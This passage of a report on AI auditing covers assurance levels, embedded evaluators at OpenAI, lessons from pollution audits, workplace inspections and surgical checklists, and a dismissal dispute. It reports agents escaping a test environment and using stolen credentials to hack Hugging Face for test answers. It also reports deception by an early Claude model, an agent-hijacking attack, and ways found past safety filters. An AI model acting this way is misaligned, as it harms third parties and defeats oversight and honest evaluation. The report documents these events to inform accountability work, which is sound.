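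Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It acknowledges the commercial interest, arguing that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't."

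The criticism of the accord is still right, and the EU code shows that it is possible to define a qualified evaluator. The interest matters more in the details. Requiring experience of certifying management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 for accreditation would favour firms good at checking procedures, and could shut out small research groups that can get a dangerous answer out of a model but have never certified anyone. Desai accepts that audits need both kinds of expertise.

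### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit of a frontier developer justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and evidence | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
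| AAL-2, several months or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; past incidents; staff interviews | Carelessness; favourable test results picked from a larger set; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
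| AAL-4, continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident records; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's own tests, compare its release records with its policy, and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They still see only a sample, so if one of a company's 20 internal systems lacks safeguards and they examine five at random, they have a 75% chance of missing it.

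AAL-3 relies partly on accounting for computing power. Auditors estimate how much computing the company's chips could have done and subtract what its declared projects used. If those projects account for only 70% of the total, the auditors can ask whether the other 30% sat idle or went to an undisclosed model. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

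They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. California's law has a revenue threshold of $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2. Companies worry more about leaks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on secured devices or at the company's offices. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because a four-month audit takes longer than the roughly 110 days between a leading developer's major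 releases.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that companies audited at a higher level cause less harm. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. The scheme would still make it harder to pass off a weak audit as a strong one. Under the accord, a three-week test of one model and a two-year examination of the whole company could both count as hiring an auditor.

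### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A pilot at OpenAI is the best guide so far to what companies will actually allow. Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

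Two pilot assessments at OpenAI are limited in time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could tell. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

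Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, though the accord defines so little that its commitments are not demanding.

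By length alone, Transluce's work resembles AAL-1 and Apollo's resembles AAL-2. Both focus on how models behave and how OpenAI tests them, so neither audits whether OpenAI follows its framework. Transluce's review could still be valuable. If a company's tests routinely miss deception, every release decision based on them is suspect, and an outsider who only queries the finished model can't detect that flaw in the tests.

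Apollo has also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether a clean report means that Apollo found nothing or that it wasn't allowed to look. OpenAI's rules for the pilot also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI had asked in September that outside assessors allow time to fix problems before publishing them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

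### What employees may tell an auditor

An auditor who works inside a company depends on its staff, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the auditor's position can be. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

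METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on one week in July, when the agents coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

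In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

| OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|
| An investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. | Korbak was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. |
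| The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". | Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. |
| The company can't do its work without a high degree of trust. | Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to their letter. |

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it means, and Korbak said the company gave him no further details. A company does need to protect valuable secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while sincerely trying to help an auditor. But the three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, this could considerably damage later audits even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know what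 they're allowed to share will say less.

Interviews are most useful for finding problems that staff know about but documents don't show. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Testing a model would not reveal this, but an auditor who could talk freely to engineers might learn of it quickly.

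SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act on it, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest written access agreements, quick independent mediation of disputes, and protected channels for whistleblowers. A company could also give auditors and staff the same written list of forbidden subjects before the work starts, and name someone who can rule on doubtful cases within a day. OpenAI's rules for the embedded assessors now include a section on discussions with employees.

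### What outside assessment has changed

In a few documented cases, outsiders' findings led a frontier developer to change a product. The clearest cases involve the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test models by agreement with the companies.

In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could combine them with a trick that hijacks the agent, then take over its session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

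| Assessment | Finding | Response | Furthest step shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | OpenAI fixed them | 4, remediation |
| UK institute, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards | 4, remediation |
| CAISI and UK institute, Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Ways to get many kinds of harmful request past the filters | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards | 4, remediation |
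| Apollo Research, early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Frequent deception; Apollo advised against release | Anthropic released a later version after further training | 4, but Apollo's influence is unclear |
| METR, Hugging Face incident, 2026 | An independent account of what the agents did and why | Unclear | 3, someone with power to act learned of it |

Apollo's influence is unclear because Anthropic was finding and correcting related faults through its own testing and might have made the same changes without Apollo's warning.

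None of these cases demonstrates the fifth step, that people were better off. This is partly because of timing for ChatGPT Agent: if CAISI found the flaws before any criminal did, there were no victims to count, and the repair may have prevented harm that no study could measure. The case for a benefit from the ChatGPT Agent repair is strong because the flaw, the attack and the repair were all specific. The case is weaker for the filters, since someone who can't get past one company's filters may find another method or use another company's model.

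Like the famous public audits, the known cases can't show how often outside assessment succeeds, because the companies decide what to publish about it. Almost all of these cases concern a model or its safeguards, and none is a complete audit of whether a company followed its framework.

Most incidents probably get no outside investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

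### Ratings of how companies keep their promises

Outsiders have also graded companies from public information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

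The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades AI companies on safety more generally. In December 2025 its highest grade was a C+, which it gave to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades combine what companies do with how good their policies are, so they are less useful for judging whether a company keeps its commitments.

Such ratings get as far as the second step, identifying shortfalls, and publishing them may embarrass a company into action. But they measure what companies disclose better than what they do. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it could score zero on that promise, the same as a company that keeps its weights on a poorly protected server. An auditor with access to both companies could tell them apart in a few days.

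## Who pays the auditor and who enforces: evidence from other industries

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else if it dislikes the report, as X did after its first audit. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient. The White House accord allows this arrangement because it doesn't define an independent auditor. Accountants, factory inspectors and pollution auditors have faced the same problem for much longer, and researchers in some of those fields have run controlled studies that nobody has yet run for AI.

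The penalty for a false report has to be large to outweigh the value of keeping a client. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth $50,000 a year, and a regulator rechecks one report in five and catches every false one it rechecks. Lying is unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds $50,000 ÷ 0.2 = $250,000. If someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor loses most of the gain from leniency, so a far smaller penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe.

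### Audit-washing

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Tréhu compare audit-washing to greenwashing, where a company gets credit for being environmentally friendly without doing the work. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it should have exposed. They give the example of Federal Trade Commission privacy settlements, which often require a company to get an outside assessment. The assessor checks the company against goals the company set for itself. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping laws.

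Honest auditors don't solve the problem if the client can ignore them. The civil rights auditors Facebook hired wrote in 2020 that some of its decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company replied that it would not make every change they wanted, and nobody could force it to.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who worked on or around AI audits. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 (65%) had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company didn't make. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because even a good auditor will sometimes give advice that a company can reasonably reject.

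Clients also control what the public learns. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, seven gave one, and only four linked to any results. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me." Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits. Some would gain work from such a law, but a disclosure rule would also help auditors like O'Neil, since clients could no longer avoid disclosure by hiring a competitor.

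The usual reply to these critics is that an imperfect audit is better than none, because it can still reveal problems, as Facebook's did, and auditors need practice to become good at the job. Financial auditing began similarly. Goodman and Tréhu write that England required company audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no common standards, training or professional status.

This is a fair argument for starting before the standards are perfect, but it doesn't show that audits improve by themselves. In the United States, Congress imposed the big reforms of financial auditing after the crash of 1929, the collapse of the energy company Enron and the financial crisis of 2008. An industry can also go on producing bad audits for years, as happened in the Indian state of Gujarat.

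### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, sample its wastewater and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The scheme had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

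In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
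| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew to expect | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted. The percentages below come from the researchers' estimates for all the pollutants together.

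| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors seem to have invented numbers that wouldn't attract attention. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

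The same firms reported differently under the two systems, so incompetence wasn't the main cause. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system than under the old one.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was 203 milligrams per litre for one common measure of water pollution, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average for that measure was 191 and the legal limit was 30. This gap helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily be chance.

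Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

The dirtiest plants reacted because the regulator was most likely to threaten them with severe penalties. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and they barely changed.

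Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could pocket higher fees if no one rechecked their work, and rechecks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

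Even so, this is the best evidence that changing how auditors work can reduce harm. The researchers measured how auditors' incentives affected both their reports and the pollution that plants released. They didn't measure illness, but less pollution in a river is much closer to a benefit for people nearby than a more accurate report is. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

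### Safety inspections in California

In Gujarat, private auditors collected the information and the regulator punished the plants, but California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, did both itself. From 1996 to 2006, it randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that the agency hadn't chosen.

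| Effect of an inspection | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 9.4% fewer | 2.1% to 17.7% fewer |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8.3% to 51.3% lower |

The cost of injuries fell by more than their number, so inspections may have prevented the more serious injuries in particular. But both intervals are wide, so the true effects on cost and number could be similar.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs because an inspection doesn't change the incentive to file a claim, but it can change what the logs show. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order the employer to fill them, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, after a few large manufacturing plants received multimillion-dollar fines for poor records, the injury rates reported by very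 large plants more than doubled.

The benefit lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business. They couldn't rule out a moderate effect on sales, where the estimate ranged from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

This is strong evidence for unannounced visits by inspectors who can impose penalties, but weaker evidence about hired auditors, who can't. It also leaves out any benefit from employers making workplaces safer because they feared an inspection, so it may understate the programme's total effect.

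Levine contrasted these inspections with a voluntary federal scheme whose members had injury rates far below the average for their industries. Employers needed a below-average rate to join and to stay in, so members' rates would have been below average even if the scheme had no effect. Comparing certified AI developers with uncertified ones could mislead in the same way if the certificate has a similar entry requirement.

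### The surgical checklist

Neither study shows what happens when an organisation has to complete a form and mostly checks itself, as with many AI impact assessments. Surgical checklists offer a comparison. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped at set points to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the number of sponges, and deaths fell by almost half.

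The checklist spread quickly, and Ontario adopted a policy that all its hospitals should use one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals started using a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
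| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was small enough to be chance. The data are compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, so they don't prove that the checklist was useless, but they do rule out a proportional fall as large as the one at the eight hospitals. A fall that large in Ontario would have meant about 350 fewer deaths there in those three months than if the death rate hadn't changed.

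Several things may explain the difference. The eight hospitals started with twice Ontario's death rate, and some were in much poorer places, so they had more room to improve. Neither study had a comparison group, so the eight hospitals might have improved anyway, or improved because their staff knew researchers were watching.

Ontario's hospitals may also have used the checklist less faithfully than they reported. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted their reports of near-perfect compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box without anyone stopping to talk. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the eight hospitals improved even though their teams didn't complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or a change in culture caused the improvement.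 If the change in culture caused it, three months may have been too short for the benefit to appear in Ontario.

In a later European study, patients whose surgeons used a checklist were less likely to die, but hospitals that use checklists may simply provide better care in general, according to the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet.

The first study suggests what a team might achieve with training and a real wish to change. Ontario's results are a better guide to what a government can expect from a mandate, because they cover ordinary hospitals and nearly 30 times as many operations. A government that makes every agency complete an AI impact assessment is in Ontario's position, and it couldn't tell from a 100% completion rate whether anyone had thought about the answers.

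### What carries over to AI

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields including finance, food, health care and transport, and reviewed research on what makes them work. They looked at how each system chooses what to audit, keeps auditors independent, gives them access, trains them and follows up on their findings. They admit that their evidence is selective and that one feature may work only alongside another. For example, access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

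Independent selection and payment of auditors should carry over to AI best, because it addresses the auditor's motives rather than the thing being audited. The same problem appears in several fields. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

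New York could apply this system to hiring software using existing methods. Employers would pay a fee to the city, which would assign auditors at random. A second auditor would recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records.

Compulsory auditor rotation has weaker support. A new auditor is less friendly with the client but knows less about its systems, and could take months to understand a large platform's data. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is this complicated.

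AI lags furthest behind other industries on **access** for auditors. Raji and colleagues found that all the established audit systems they examined give auditors some access to confidential information. They argue that trade secrecy doesn't justify refusing access, because an auditor can test a system without taking a copy. But access can be worthless if the company controls it. One researcher found that factory audits by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and the workers' interviews beforehand.

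**Training and accreditation** can make auditors more consistent. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review helped. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates and still invented readings. Accreditation addresses a lack of skill, but does much less about incentives to do the work badly. In algorithm auditing, 75 of the people surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked accreditation last among their priorities for regulation.

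**Publishing food inspection results** improved compliance in some studies and had no effect in others. American regulators of financial auditors keep certain defects in an audit firm's work confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months, and publish them if it doesn't. A similar rule might suit AI, because it would give developers a reason to repair a security flaw quickly without first revealing it to criminals. But 12 months would be far too long, since an AI model may be obsolete by then.

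#### Where there is nothing to meter

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because a second person could take a sample from the same pipe about ten days later and expect a similar reading. Many of the questions that AI auditors face can't be checked by repeating a measurement in this way.

| Question for the auditor | Could a second auditor recheck the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is the hospital's impact ratio 0.70? | Yes, from the same records |
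| Did every customer get the version with safety filters? | Yes, if the company kept complete logs |
| Can the model help someone make a weapon? | Partly, because a more skilled tester may get more out of it |
| Does the platform damage public debate? | Not without first agreeing on what counts as damage |

A regulator could copy the Gujarat system almost exactly for the first two questions, but an accuracy bonus could backfire for the last. If nobody knows the right answer, the fund can only reward auditors for agreeing with each other, and they would soon learn to report whatever they expected the next auditor to report. The answer can also depend on the measure of bias, as it did with Amsterdam's welfare model, so two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

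Audits are also hard to evaluate when the harm is rare. The California researchers could count injuries because dangerous workplaces have them every year. If an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, that year will usually pass without one, whether the audit was good or worthless. Regulators can still recheck whether the auditor ran the tests, read the logs and reported the failures, but they can't judge from the outcome whether the auditor was right.

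The White House accord also has too few signatories for a convincing randomised trial. Only six companies signed it, whereas Duflo and colleagues had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms to assign at random. Few auditors have the skill to examine those six companies, but an outside body could still choose each company's auditor from a short approved list, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. Hiring software would suit a trial better, because thousands of employers use it.

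#### Who acts on an honest report

Better auditors also need a regulator that acts on what they find. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off power or water at about 10% of the plants, so the worst polluters had a reason to clean up once they expected honest readings. New York's hiring law puts little such pressure on employers. Even if an audit honestly measured a very low impact ratio, the employer would have little reason to change, much like the Gujarat plants just over the pollution limit.
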